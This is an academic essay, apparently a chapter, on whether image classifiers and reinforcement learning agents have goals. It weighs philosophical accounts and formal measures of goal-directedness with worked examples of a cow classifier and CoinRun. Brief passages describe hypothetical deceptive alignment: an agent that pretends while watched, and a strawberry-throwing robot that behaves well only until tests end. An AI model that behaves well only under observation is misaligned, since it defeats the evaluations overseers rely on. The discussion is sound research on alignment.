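The counterpart of the shopping list here is the task the engineers had in mind. If the trained classifier does something else, the error is in the classifier, just as it was in the man's shopping. The unsatisfied desire therefore belongs to the engineers, not the classifier.

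### One end by many routes

Other philosophers identify goals by how a process unfolds. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the account of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who named two marks of a goal-directed system. The first is plasticity, the ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different paths, which Richard Braithwaite had proposed as a mark in 1953. The second is persistence, which means that the system adjusts internally to stay on course when something disturbs it. The human body shows both when it keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. Nagel did not consider the knee reflex goal-directed.

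A classifier's answer looks much more like the knee reflex. The classifier runs a fixed series of calculations on the photo and outputs a label. It has no chance to detect a disturbance and try another way, whereas the CoinRun agent has such chances throughout a level, for instance when an enemy blocks its path.

Mapping many inputs to one output is too common to be evidence of a goal. A classifier gives thousands of different photos the label "cow", which looks like reaching one end from many starting points, but a marble also reaches the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the side. Nagel added a further condition to exclude processes like that.

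A better answer is that training has both marks of goal-directedness. If an engineer disturbs the parameters halfway through, the training algorithm will usually bring the loss back down by a different path. However, this shows only that the training process is goal-directed, and the corrections stop when training stops. The finished classifier is a product of that process, much as a bottle cap is a product of its designer's search.

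Andrew Woodfield, another philosopher whom Okasha discusses, held that the core idea of goal-directedness involves wanting something, and that we extend it to processes that come from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel objected that this condition is too strict, because a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed even though nothing in the tadpole's genes resembles a desire. The background rule does not meet Woodfield's condition, because checking whether some pixels are green is not much like wanting anything.

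Even when behaviour is clearly goal-directed, it can be hard to tell what the goal is. *Mistakes in action*, a paper on goals in biology, argues that animals and other living systems start and stop goal-directed actions in response to markers for their goals, not the goals themselves. Relying on a marker therefore doesn't make it the goal. If the cow classifier did have a goal, its reliance on grass would be compatible with a goal of detecting grass or a goal of detecting cows, with grass as the marker.

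Okasha's discussion of plankton shows a related gap, between what an organism tracks and the benefit that explains why it tracks it. Some freshwater plankton change their depth over the course of the day. In 1973, Larry Wright took their goal to be constant light, which one can test with artificial lamps, but thought the behaviour's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely something like avoiding predators. The gap exists on either account. Photos of cows on beaches are a similar test. They show that the classifier tracks the ground, but not what its labels are for.

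### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. It also snaps at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. One can say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly, or that it correctly detected a small dark thing, which is all it ever detects. Jerry Fodor called a version of this problem the disjunction problem. If both flies and pellets set off the frog's internal signal, one could take the signal to mean "fly or pellet", in which case the signal is never wrong.

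A cow classifier that relies on grass labels a camel on grass as a cow and misses a cow on a beach, much as a frog snaps at a pellet and ignores a fly that sits still. We can say either that the classifier is detecting cows and making mistakes, or that it is detecting grass correctly. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a similar worry that engineers may think they have trained an image model to recognize birds when it has learned some alien set of images.

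One family of theories, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, derives the standards for correct representation from a mechanism's biological function. A signal can fail to indicate what it is supposed to indicate, just as a heart can fail to do what hearts are for. The main objection, according to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, is that functions are too indeterminate to settle what a signal means. For example, the frog's detector spread because it helped frogs catch small dark things and because those things were food. Ruth Millikan emphasizes what the rest of the animal needs the signal to indicate, which is food, while Karen Neander emphasizes the small, dark, moving things that the detector itself responds to. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists four candidates for the content of one group of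 neurons: prey, flying insect, small target and black dot.

For the classifier, training takes the place of natural selection and leaves the same gap. The algorithm kept parameter values that produced the right labels on the 1,000 training photos. Every cow in those photos stood on grass, so "kept because it detected cows" and "kept because it detected grass" are equally good summaries. Saying instead that training selected for matching the labels, whatever they meant, leaves open the right label for a beach photo, because nobody labelled any beach photos during training. The answer depends on what the labellers would have written, and therefore on their intentions.

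Bennett proposes a way to attribute errors to animals without appealing to evolution. Suppose an animal usually catches flies but sometimes takes in a fly-sized piece of bark. We could say that it always thinks it is getting a fly, that it recognizes each thing for what it is, that it always thinks it is getting a fly or a piece of bark, or that it always thinks it is getting something small and dark. Only the first description allows it to be wrong. Bennett chooses between them by looking at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it also catches flies in other ways and passes up other chances to eat bark, that is evidence that it wanted a fly. If it has no other dealings with flies or bark, we perhaps shouldn't explain this behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires at all.

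The cow classifier only labels photos, so it has no other behaviour to examine. The method might work better for a larger model that also answers questions about the photos. If such a model called the beach animal a camel but described its horns and udder correctly, we would have some reason to say it was mistaken about the animal.

The other possible standard of error is what the designers or owners want. Bennett discusses Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts both US quarters and a Panamanian coin. The Panamanian coin counts as a fake when the machine is in the United States, but the quarter does after the machine has spent years in Panama. Dennett held that the owners' wishes determine which coin is the fake, and thought evolution plays a similar role for animals. Bennett replies that the machine is too simple to need a standard of its own, so we can say it makes no errors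 and still attribute errors to animals with complex behaviour.

For the cow classifier, the designers' intention seems the better standard, because it gives an answer for beach photos and the training record does not. But goal misgeneralization requires a second standard, since the model has to succeed at something that counts as its own goal while failing at what people wanted. An approach like Neander's might supply one by treating "detect green ground" as the function that training gave the network. The network would then perform that function perfectly while doing badly at what its designers intended. This would still leave open whether such a function counts as a goal.

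### A function without a goal

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that a classifier does not have a goal. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency, which has three conditions. An internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets all three. So does AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with photos of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the "panda" output partly because of the correlation. Butlin takes this as a reason to reject Dretske's theory. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but a heart also has a function without being an agent with goals.

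What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is a history of learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the value of an output as a step towards something later. Reinforcement learning does have this sensitivity. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

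R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it has reached, a′ is the best action there by its current estimates, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The middle term passes credit back to earlier actions, so an action that earns nothing itself gets a higher estimate if it leads to a state from which reward is available. In CoinRun, for example, jumping over a crate earns no points but makes it possible to reach the coin.

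When a classifier is trained, the algorithm compares its label for each photo with the correct one, and its answer has no effect on which photo comes next. Butlin adds that even if the answers did affect later inputs, this kind of training would not take account of it. This applies to spam filters, which he also lists among the systems that don't seem to be agents. Spammers may change their messages in response to what a filter blocks, but ordinary training on labelled messages does not teach the filter to exploit this.

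Butlin's account also counts against treating classification as a one-step game in which a correct label earns a point. He considers bandit problems, in which a system learns which of several options gives the most reward. He says these systems are not generally agents, even though they receive rewards, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. The same is true of a classifier that earns points for its labels.

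If engineers recorded every move of the CoinRun agent and trained a second network, by supervised learning, to copy them, both networks would run past the coin to the end of the level. Butlin holds that only the first is an agent, because agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions. In the copy's case, instrumental value explains only why the training data looked as it did. If goal misgeneralization requires a goal in Butlin's sense, only the first network's failure qualifies, although no test of their behaviour could tell the two apart. This may be acceptable in a theory of agency, but it would be awkward in a safety standard, since both networks would do the same damage.

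Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) could support a different objection. He argues that supervised learning, broadly understood as learning driven by evaluative feedback, underlies systems from language models to game-playing agents, and that these systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the feedback. Butlin's sharp line might then look like a difference of degree. Butlin could reply that the additional work is what matters, because in Q-learning it brings in the value of the next state. Rothschild is writing about how humans learn, and his argument is compatible with that reply.

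### A misread panda

AI safety researchers have had a version of this argument among themselves. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed measuring how well a system copes with new situations on two scales, one for its capabilities and one for its alignment with the intended objective. A system whose capabilities fail scores low on the first scale, while a system whose goal misgeneralizes scores high on the first and low on the second. Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two separately.

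In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, someone asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of the objective. Another person offered a panda image that a classifier had misclassified, and argued that only the model's capabilities could have failed because it was "only a classifier" with no mesa-optimizer inside it. Someone then asked why this was not a failure of the objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

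This part of the exchange is mostly a disagreement over the meaning of "objective". The person who offered the panda example used the word, as Hubinger and colleagues do, for something that an optimizer represents internally, and the conclusion follows from that definition. The person who replied used it for the task that people had set.

One commenter suggested that if the panda was not a capability failure, it was a case of Goodharting, which means pursuing a measure at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. The training loss rewards a classifier for using fragile features that work on ordinary photos, and does little to make it cope with images altered to fool it. The commenter gave robots that plan by searching as a clearer example of a capability failure. Their programmers write the reward function by hand, so the objective is clear, but in a new environment the search may be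 too weak to find a good plan.

Even this example can be reinterpreted. If we assume that the robot plans perfectly, we can infer from its clumsy movements that it must want something else. The same commenter thought this inference went too far. People can often tell incompetence from bad intentions, and researchers can run experiments, such as tuning a model briefly or changing its prompt, to see what it can do. The commenter also argued that the distinction matters because capability failures may disappear as models grow while alignment failures get worse, though this prediction could turn out to be false.

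Another commenter on Mikulik's post, William_S, suggested a way to measure capability separately. Researchers would infer a reward function from what the system does in the new situation, then count the training steps a new system needs to do equally well on that reward. For the cow classifier, the inferred reward would be a point for each label that matches the ground, which a new network could probably learn very quickly. For the CoinRun agent, the new network would have to learn to run, jump and avoid enemies. The measure would probably rate the classifier as far less competent than the agent, which fits the common feeling that only the agent's failure is impressive. It would not show whether the classifier could recognize a cow on a beach.

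### A lander that does not search

A thought experiment from the same debates describes an agent that does no internal search. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train a lunar lander to touch down on a landing pad, defined as any patch of ground between two flags. In training the pad is always red. The lander learns three rules: if the red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if the red is to the right, it does the reverse; and if the red is directly below, it fires both at 35%. On a real mission the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, and the lander guides itself smoothly into the crater.

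The lander doesn't compare plans or represent an objective, but it fails in the way people fear agents will. We can say that it is mistaken about where the pad is, or that its goal is to reach red ground. It locates the red ground correctly, so new information about the terrain might not correct its behavior.

At each step, the lander's program classifies the view into one of three classes and returns a fixed response. This step is no more sophisticated than the background rule. The lander appears to have a goal because the program repeats the step. If something pushes the lander too far to one side, the red ground appears on the other side, and the next classification steers it back. By Nagel's criteria, the lander has persistence and at least some plasticity. So a rule that shows no sign of a goal when it labels single photos can produce goal-directed behaviour once its outputs affect its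 next inputs. For people who worry about consequences, what engineers connect a classifier to may matter more than what kind of model it is.

People who tie dangerous goals to internal search reply that one can describe the lander as an optimizer whose objective has several parts, with a switch that selects among them. But one can describe anything this way, even a bottle cap. They also doubt that a system could become capable enough to pose a serious risk without searching. This second argument, about which designs can become powerful, is harder to dismiss, though its defenders are somewhat uncertain about it.

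Some people go further and doubt that there is a clear line between optimizers and other AI systems, since any system that does a task well is in some sense optimizing for it. But one can distinguish systems that store which responses worked in similar cases from systems that predict the results of each option in order to rank them. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), an introduction for general readers, puts a classifier of dogs and cats in the first group, "executing learned behaviors, like an insect". To show why the difference matters, it describes a robot that learns to throw strawberries at the brightest object around, which in training is a shiny metal bucket. If the robot has only reflexes, it will throw them at a streetlight the first time its makers test it at night, and they can fix it. A robot that plans ahead might put them in the bucket until the tests are over.

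### Which disagreements are only about words

One way to find the verbal disputes is to imagine that everyone knows all the facts. Suppose two researchers know how the engineers trained the cow classifier, what each part of it computes, and how it would label any photo. If one says that it has the wrong goal and the other says that it has a false belief, they are disagreeing about words, because they expect the same labels and would recommend the same remedy of adding photos of cows on beaches.

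The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal can matter for an agent with separate parts for prediction and scoring, because better predictions would fix only the false belief. Dennett and Bennett's dispute over thermostats is mostly about words, since they agree about what thermostats do and that talk of beliefs is more useful when behaviour is richer. The disagreement over the copy of the CoinRun agent is also about how to use a word, at least for someone who only wants to predict what the copy will do.

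Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same vocabulary. Researchers could still disagree about whether the cow classifier computes the animal's outline without using it, which is a fact about the network, and about whether larger models misread pandas less often, which can be measured. The lunar lander also matters for inspection in practice. A tool that looks for a represented objective inside a model would find none in the lander, and its users might wrongly conclude that the lander was safe.

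### Doing without hidden goals

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, suggests a way around many of these questions. Researchers often call an agent aligned if its true goal matches the one its designers intended. Plaut points out that an agent that cares only about making paperclips may behave well if it has no opportunity to break the law, or if it is pretending while people watch. Calling it misaligned at that point means appealing to a "true internal goal", which nobody can observe directly and which may not be a coherent concept. Since behaviour is what ultimately matters, Plaut prefers to ask whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and if it doesn't, that is misgeneralization regardless of what the system is like inside.

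This behavioural description works well for classifiers. "The classifier's accuracy did not carry over from meadows to beaches" is true on every theory in this debate, and engineers can test it without deciding what goal, if any, the classifier has. But the description is too broad, because it applies equally to a classifier that sorts by the type of ground and to one that answers at random on beaches, although the first classifier's errors are much easier to predict and exploit. Plaut intends this description to complement talk of goals rather than replace it, because it still matters whether a system that caused harm was trying to avoid it.

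Plaut's experiments with CoinRun suggest that methods for noticing one kind of misgeneralization may not work for another. He and several collaborators let a trained agent hand control to a mentor when it seemed to be in an unfamiliar situation. Two simple methods worked best. In one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability, and in the other it asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Researchers have studied such detection widely in image classification but less in agents. Plaut suspects that a small yellow coin in a new place is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. If so, the difficulty may have more to do with the size of the visible change than with agency, and misgeneralization would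 be just as hard to detect in a classifier that relied on an equally small detail.

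## Mathematical results on reading an objective from a decision rule

Several mathematical results bear on whether a decision rule, such as answering "cow" whenever the ground is green, has an objective. The simplest seems to prove the broad view that every learned rule has one.

### A reward for every rule

Even a brick has an objective in the weak sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because one can reward it for doing exactly what it does. For any rule h that gives an output h(x) for each input x, the corresponding reward for giving output y is:

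r_h(x, y) = 1 if y = h(x), and 0 otherwise

The rule h earns the largest possible reward on every input, so it is optimal for r_h. For the background rule, r_h gives one point for "cow" on green ground and one point for "camel" on beige ground.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a version of this construction on an agent's whole history of observations and actions to show that if acceptable behaviour is possible, some reward function leads to it. Their example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history is acceptable. They call the example trivial, and add that a model might still be unable to represent such a reward or learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

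The label scores inside an image classifier also look like a reward function, since the classifier always returns the label with the highest score. But they are only one of many reward functions that fit its outputs. Doubling all the scores, or replacing them with r_h, would not change any label it returns.

Neither argument uses any fact about the rule, so both apply to any rule, even a random one. Suppose someone labels each of 100 beach photos by coin toss and stores the labels in a table. The table is optimal for the reward that gives a point for agreeing with the table. A classifier that fails completely is likewise optimal for the reward function that rewards its exact errors. If being optimal for some reward were enough for having a goal, no model could have a capability failure, because anything it did out of distribution would count as competent pursuit of some goal. Like the beliefs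 one could attribute to the lectern in Dennett's example, the reward predicts nothing new, because one must already know h to write down r_h.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that any measure of goal-directedness must avoid this result. A measure can do so by penalizing complicated reward functions, or by basing the reward only on the effects of the system's outputs, not on the outputs themselves.

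### The same labels from opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, because a reward function alone does not produce behaviour. The planner turns a reward function into a decision rule, and it contains all of the system's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a decision rule π if p(R) = π.

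They are mainly interested in inferring what people want, but their basic theorem covers any deterministic rule. For every rule and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose the planner that ignores the reward and returns π. At least four pairs explain the background rule:

| Reward | Planner | What the classifier "wants" |
|---|---|---|
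| 1 for matching the ground | Choose the label with the highest reward | To sort by ground, and it succeeds |
| 0 for everything | Ignore the reward and sort by ground | Nothing |
| −1 for matching the ground | Choose the label with the lowest reward | To avoid matching the ground, and it always fails |
| 1 for naming the animal | Choose the label that seems best, believing that green ground means a cow | To name the animal, but it has a false belief |

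The top three rows adapt pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct for an arbitrary rule, and the bottom row is the "right goal, false belief" description of the classifier. All four produce the same label for every photo. More data would not help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows the rule completely. Some other ambiguities in inferring rewards disappear if the observer watches an optimal agent in enough environments, but this one remains because the observer doesn't know how rational the system is.

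Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applying a pair's planner to its reward yields π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. A few extra instructions turn π into any of the pairs in the top three rows, so those pairs are all close to the minimum. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also takes very little extra code, so simplicity cannot be used to tell a goal from its opposite. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such steps are short.

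Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that for people the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. The same is probably true of the cow classifier, because the false-belief description has to specify what a cow is, and the background rule never uses that information. Simplicity therefore counts against that description, but "wants to sort by ground", "wants nothing" and "wants the opposite" are almost equally simple.

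Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's preferences must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. For the classifier, one plausible assumption is that a system that does the same thing every time is not failing at what it wants every time, which rules out "wants the opposite". An assumption that favours "wants to sort by ground" over "wants nothing" is harder to find.

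### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test for exactly this choice. They describe a system in two ways, as a device that maps inputs to outputs and as an agent that pursues a goal, and calculate which description better predicts what it does. Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. They write τ for a trajectory, meaning a record of what a system observed and did, and define two probabilities:

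p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

In the top formula, η_agt(R) is the prior probability of the reward function R, and p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. The agent mixture p_agt(τ) is the sum of their products over all candidate reward functions. The device mixture p_dev(τ) is the corresponding sum over all candidate devices d. If an agent and a device are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent given τ is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

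"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Definition 2.1) defines a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for its trajectories there. Here p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) are the probabilities of a trajectory τ under a mixture of agents, which pursue rewards, and a mixture of devices, which do not. One can then use Bayes' rule to infer which reward the policy appears to pursue.

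The test avoids the trivial construction because each mixture divides its probability among all its members. If there are many devices and few goals, each device gets a tiny share, and behaviour that fits a simple goal is more probable under the agent mixture. In the original experiments, a system moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, so there were four possible goals. A device could respond to its last move and to the kind of cell in front of it, which allowed about 10^14 deterministic rules. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture gave its path about 940 times the probability the device mixture did. The test also identified an agent that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and it classified a system that ran in circles as a device.

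Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of behaviour on a 20-by-20 grid. A smaller −log p means the mixture predicted the behaviour better.

| Behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from a new starting point, unless it comes across a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
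| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Walking to the usual place after the goal has moved is goal misgeneralization, because the behaviour is agent-like but earns little reward. The random movement is a capability failure, and the odds from the test are about 14 to 1 that a device produced it.

The formula separates the agents from the devices in the table, but these cases were unusually clear. The researchers generated the trajectories from simple instructions instead of training a network to produce them. They also gave each agent its exact position, but gave each device only the kind of cell it was facing. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over objectives is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

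### Twenty-five squares and twenty-five photos

Neither paper applies the test to a classifier. The following derivation is the author's own, and it begins with a small grid for comparison.

On an open five-by-five grid with four possible moves, a fixed movement rule assigns a move to each square, so there are 4^25 rules, or about 10^15. But there are only 25 goals of the form "reach this square".

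Suppose we observe one move from each of the 24 squares other than one corner, and every move is a step along a shortest path to that corner. Eight of these squares have only one such step, and the other 16 have two. An agent that wants to reach the corner, and chooses at random between equally good steps, makes exactly the observed moves with probability 1/2^16. Multiplying by the prior of 1/25 for this goal gives about 1 in 1.6 million. A movement rule picked at random matches all 24 moves with probability 1/4^24, or about 1 in 280 trillion. The agent description is therefore at least 170 million times as probable.

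Now take 25 photos and two labels. There are 2^25 possible labelling rules, about 34 million. If we treat labelling a photo as a one-step decision, each rule h is optimal for its own reward r_h, so there are also 34 million rewards of this kind. Let both descriptions allow for the same error rate, ε. An agent pursuing r_h gives the label h(x) with probability 1 − ε and the other label with probability ε. A device that follows h does exactly the same. For any record τ of photos and labels, then:

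p_agt(τ | r_h) = p_dev(τ | h)

If each reward also has the same prior probability as its rule, so that η_agt(r_h) = η_dev(h), the two sums are equal term by term:

p_agt(τ) = p_dev(τ)

The probability that the classifier is an agent stays at 1/2 whatever labels it gives. Definition 2.1 requires p_agt to be larger than p_dev, so the background rule's failure on the beach photos does not count as goal misgeneralization. With matching priors, no classifier's failure counts, however many photos or labels there are.

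The results differ because the planner does more computation in the grid than for the classifier. In the grid, it turns one target square and a map into 24 moves. For the classifier, it only looks up which label gets the reward, so the reward has to contain the entire labelling rule. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make a related objection to the test in *Discovering Agents*. They argue that if a system makes only a single binary choice, its behaviour already has such a short description that no goal could compress it further.

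The tie depends on the matching priors. Suppose the agent mixture contains only ten rewards that are easy to state, such as "match the animal" and "match the ground", while the device mixture contains every possible lookup table for 100 photos. The background rule fits one of the ten rewards perfectly, so p_agt is at least 1/10 if we ignore errors. A random table matches the classifier's labels with probability 1/2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. The classifier now looks overwhelmingly like an agent, and its failure on the beach photos meets Definition 2.1. But the tie returns if we also replace the lookup tables with the ten corresponding rules, such as "answer by the ground", so the apparent evidence for a goal came from giving only the agent mixture a short list.

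A sceptic could do the same in the grid by replacing the 10^15 movement rules with 25 rules of the form "step towards this square". The agent description would then lose its advantage there too. However, each of those rules has to compute shortest paths, so the devices would contain the agent's planner. Orseau and colleagues state a general version of this point for priors that favour short programs, under which the device description of an agent is longer than the agent description by at most the length of an interpreter that can run agents. Avoiding that extra length can matter for a system that navigates a maze, but choosing whichever of two labels has the higher reward requires almost no planning.

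A prior that favours short programs can instead make the device description more probable. If each extra bit of program halves the prior, and turning a labelling rule into a reward takes ten extra bits, the device description becomes 1,024 times as probable as the agent description for every classifier. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. In one version of the test, they suggest a penalty on goals to stop everything from looking like an agent.

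Their example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is a harder case. The network can play well without any search, mapping a position directly to a move much as a classifier maps a photo to a label. Orseau and colleagues argue that it still makes sense to describe the network in terms of goals, because "it wants to win at the game of go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. "It answers by the colour of the ground" is also far shorter than a list of the cow classifier's weights, but it doesn't mention a goal. A short description of good go moves that doesn't mention winning is much harder to find.

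### Changing what the outputs do

Another problem with the agents-and-devices test, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is in the optimal position to stop the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its decision rule if its actions had different effects.

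The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but because of ice it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips to the opposite side, the mouse should start choosing left, provided it has a chance to learn about the change.

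A changed response is not enough on its own, so Kenton and colleagues add a check in which the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it. A mouse that was choosing for the sake of the cheese then has no reason to respond to where the cheese is. Similar experiments show what the mouse values for its own sake. If its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under fairly strong assumptions, a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every objective in a system.

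Suppose a farm connects the cow classifier to a gate, so that the label "cow" sends an animal to the pasture and "camel" sends it to a sandy pen. An engineer then swaps the wires. The frozen classifier, whose parameters no longer change, keeps giving the same labels and sends the animals the wrong way, so by this criterion it is not an agent. But the criterion also excludes the CoinRun network, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, once its training has ended. Kenton and colleagues write that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, because it is frozen and will not adapt when its actions have different effects.

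The answer changes if we include the training process. Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning policy together with its training as an agent, because retraining in a different environment would produce a different policy. The same reasoning seems to cover supervised learning. If the engineers had scored "camel" as the right answer for cows, training would have produced a classifier with the labels reversed. If every label had earned the same score, training would not have favored any label. So the classifier and its training process together pass both parts of the test, and their objective is a good score on the training photos.

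The classifier does not pursue anything to do with the gate. If the engineer swaps the wires but leaves the labels on the training photos alone, retraining produces the same classifier. Retraining would produce a different one if the gate's results affected which answers the engineer scored as correct. Kenton and colleagues describe such a case, in which a recommender system chooses content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If the designers built that model from data on past users' behavior, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system can then be said to influence people in a goal-directed way, although its designers may have used predicted clicks precisely to avoid this.

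On this account, it is hard to find anything with the wrong goal. The training process has the objective the engineers gave it, and it scored perfectly on the training photos. The frozen classifier makes the errors on the beach photos, but it has no objective. The same is true of CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the frozen network went past the coin. A system would have a wrong goal in this sense only if it kept adapting after training in pursuit of something its designers did not intend.

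*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the same criterion. It notes that conditions for agency in AI are usually much looser than those for people. But this criterion is strict in at least one respect, because a network that skilfully avoids enemies for a whole level does not meet it.

### How well a goal predicts the labels

MacDermott and colleagues replace this yes-or-no answer with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's outputs that comes from assuming that it pursues a particular utility function U, compared with guessing at random. For a single decision among k options, it is:

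MEG_U(π) = max_β E[log π_β(y | x)] + log k

Here π_β models a system that chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), and E is the average over what the real system π does. The number β measures how reliably the system pursues U, and one picks the value that best predicts π's behavior. Setting β = 0 amounts to guessing at random, so MEG is never negative.

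In their version of the mouse example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69. One that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The cow classifier has the same structure, with the ground in place of the smell and the label in place of the move. The author calculated the scores below. The balanced set contains equal numbers of cows and camels, half of each on grass and half on sand.

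| Photos | MEG for naming the animal | MEG for matching the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training photos | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Balanced set | 0 | 0.69 |
| 100 cows on beaches | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The classifier scores 0.69 for naming the animals on beaches even though it got all of them wrong, because under MEG consistent failure is as informative as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.

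The column for matching the ground is the best mathematical support for the broad view. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might differ from spurious ones by continuing to predict behaviour when the distribution changes, though they leave this extension to future work. By that standard, "match the ground" is the classifier's true goal and "name the animal" is a spurious one.

This conclusion requires us to count a match between the label and the ground as an outcome that the classifier brings about. MacDermott and colleagues warn against measuring goals too close to the outputs. With flexible enough utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. This is the trivial construction again, since a match between a label and a photo is little more than the label itself. If we count only effects further out in the world, the score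 depends on what people connect the classifier to. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot influence, so a classifier whose labels affect nothing else scores 0. Once it controls the gate, it scores 0.69 for sending animals on green ground to the pasture, although nothing inside it has changed.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the measure's score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random. The highest possible score is the natural logarithm of the number of options, added up over all decisions, so a long game can provide more evidence than the label for a single photo. One choice between two labels can score at most 0.69, while 100 moves with four options each can score up to about 139.

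MEG can also compare the frozen classifier alone with the classifier and its training process taken together. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the engineers count "cow" or "camel" as the right answer for cows. If the toss comes before training, the finished classifier gets every training photo right either way, and MEG for the training score is 0.69 per photo. If the toss comes after training, the frozen classifier's answers match the scoring only half the time, and MEG is 0. This matches the result in *Discovering Agents*.

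A later paper, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by making full use of its relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model uses them fully, 0 means that it does no better than random, and a negative score means that it does worse than random. If the cow classifier can recognize a cow's shape, its 0 out of 100 on the beach photos gives it a negative score for naming animals. If it can't, even full use of its capabilities would do no better than a coin toss, so the measure gives no meaningful score. The measure is also designed for systems that receive the task as part of their input. The cow classifier receives only a photo, so nobody can instruct it to name the animal.

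*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects the search for an objective measure. It argues that such numbers measure only how well a formal model fits a system, and that MEG gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. The cow classifier supports part of this criticism, because its score for the same labels depends on which outcomes we count. But the score isn't arbitrary, since any two people who use the balanced photos will get 0.69 for "match the ground" and 0 for "name the animal".

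MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internals might eventually show which variables it is directed towards, in a way that remains valid when conditions change. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* is sceptical of this too, because it is also hard to say where goal-directedness begins in accounts based on internal mechanisms. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) nevertheless studies internal representations alongside behaviour. Its main reason is that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of the right objective as systems become more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

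## Experiments on image classifiers that learn the wrong feature

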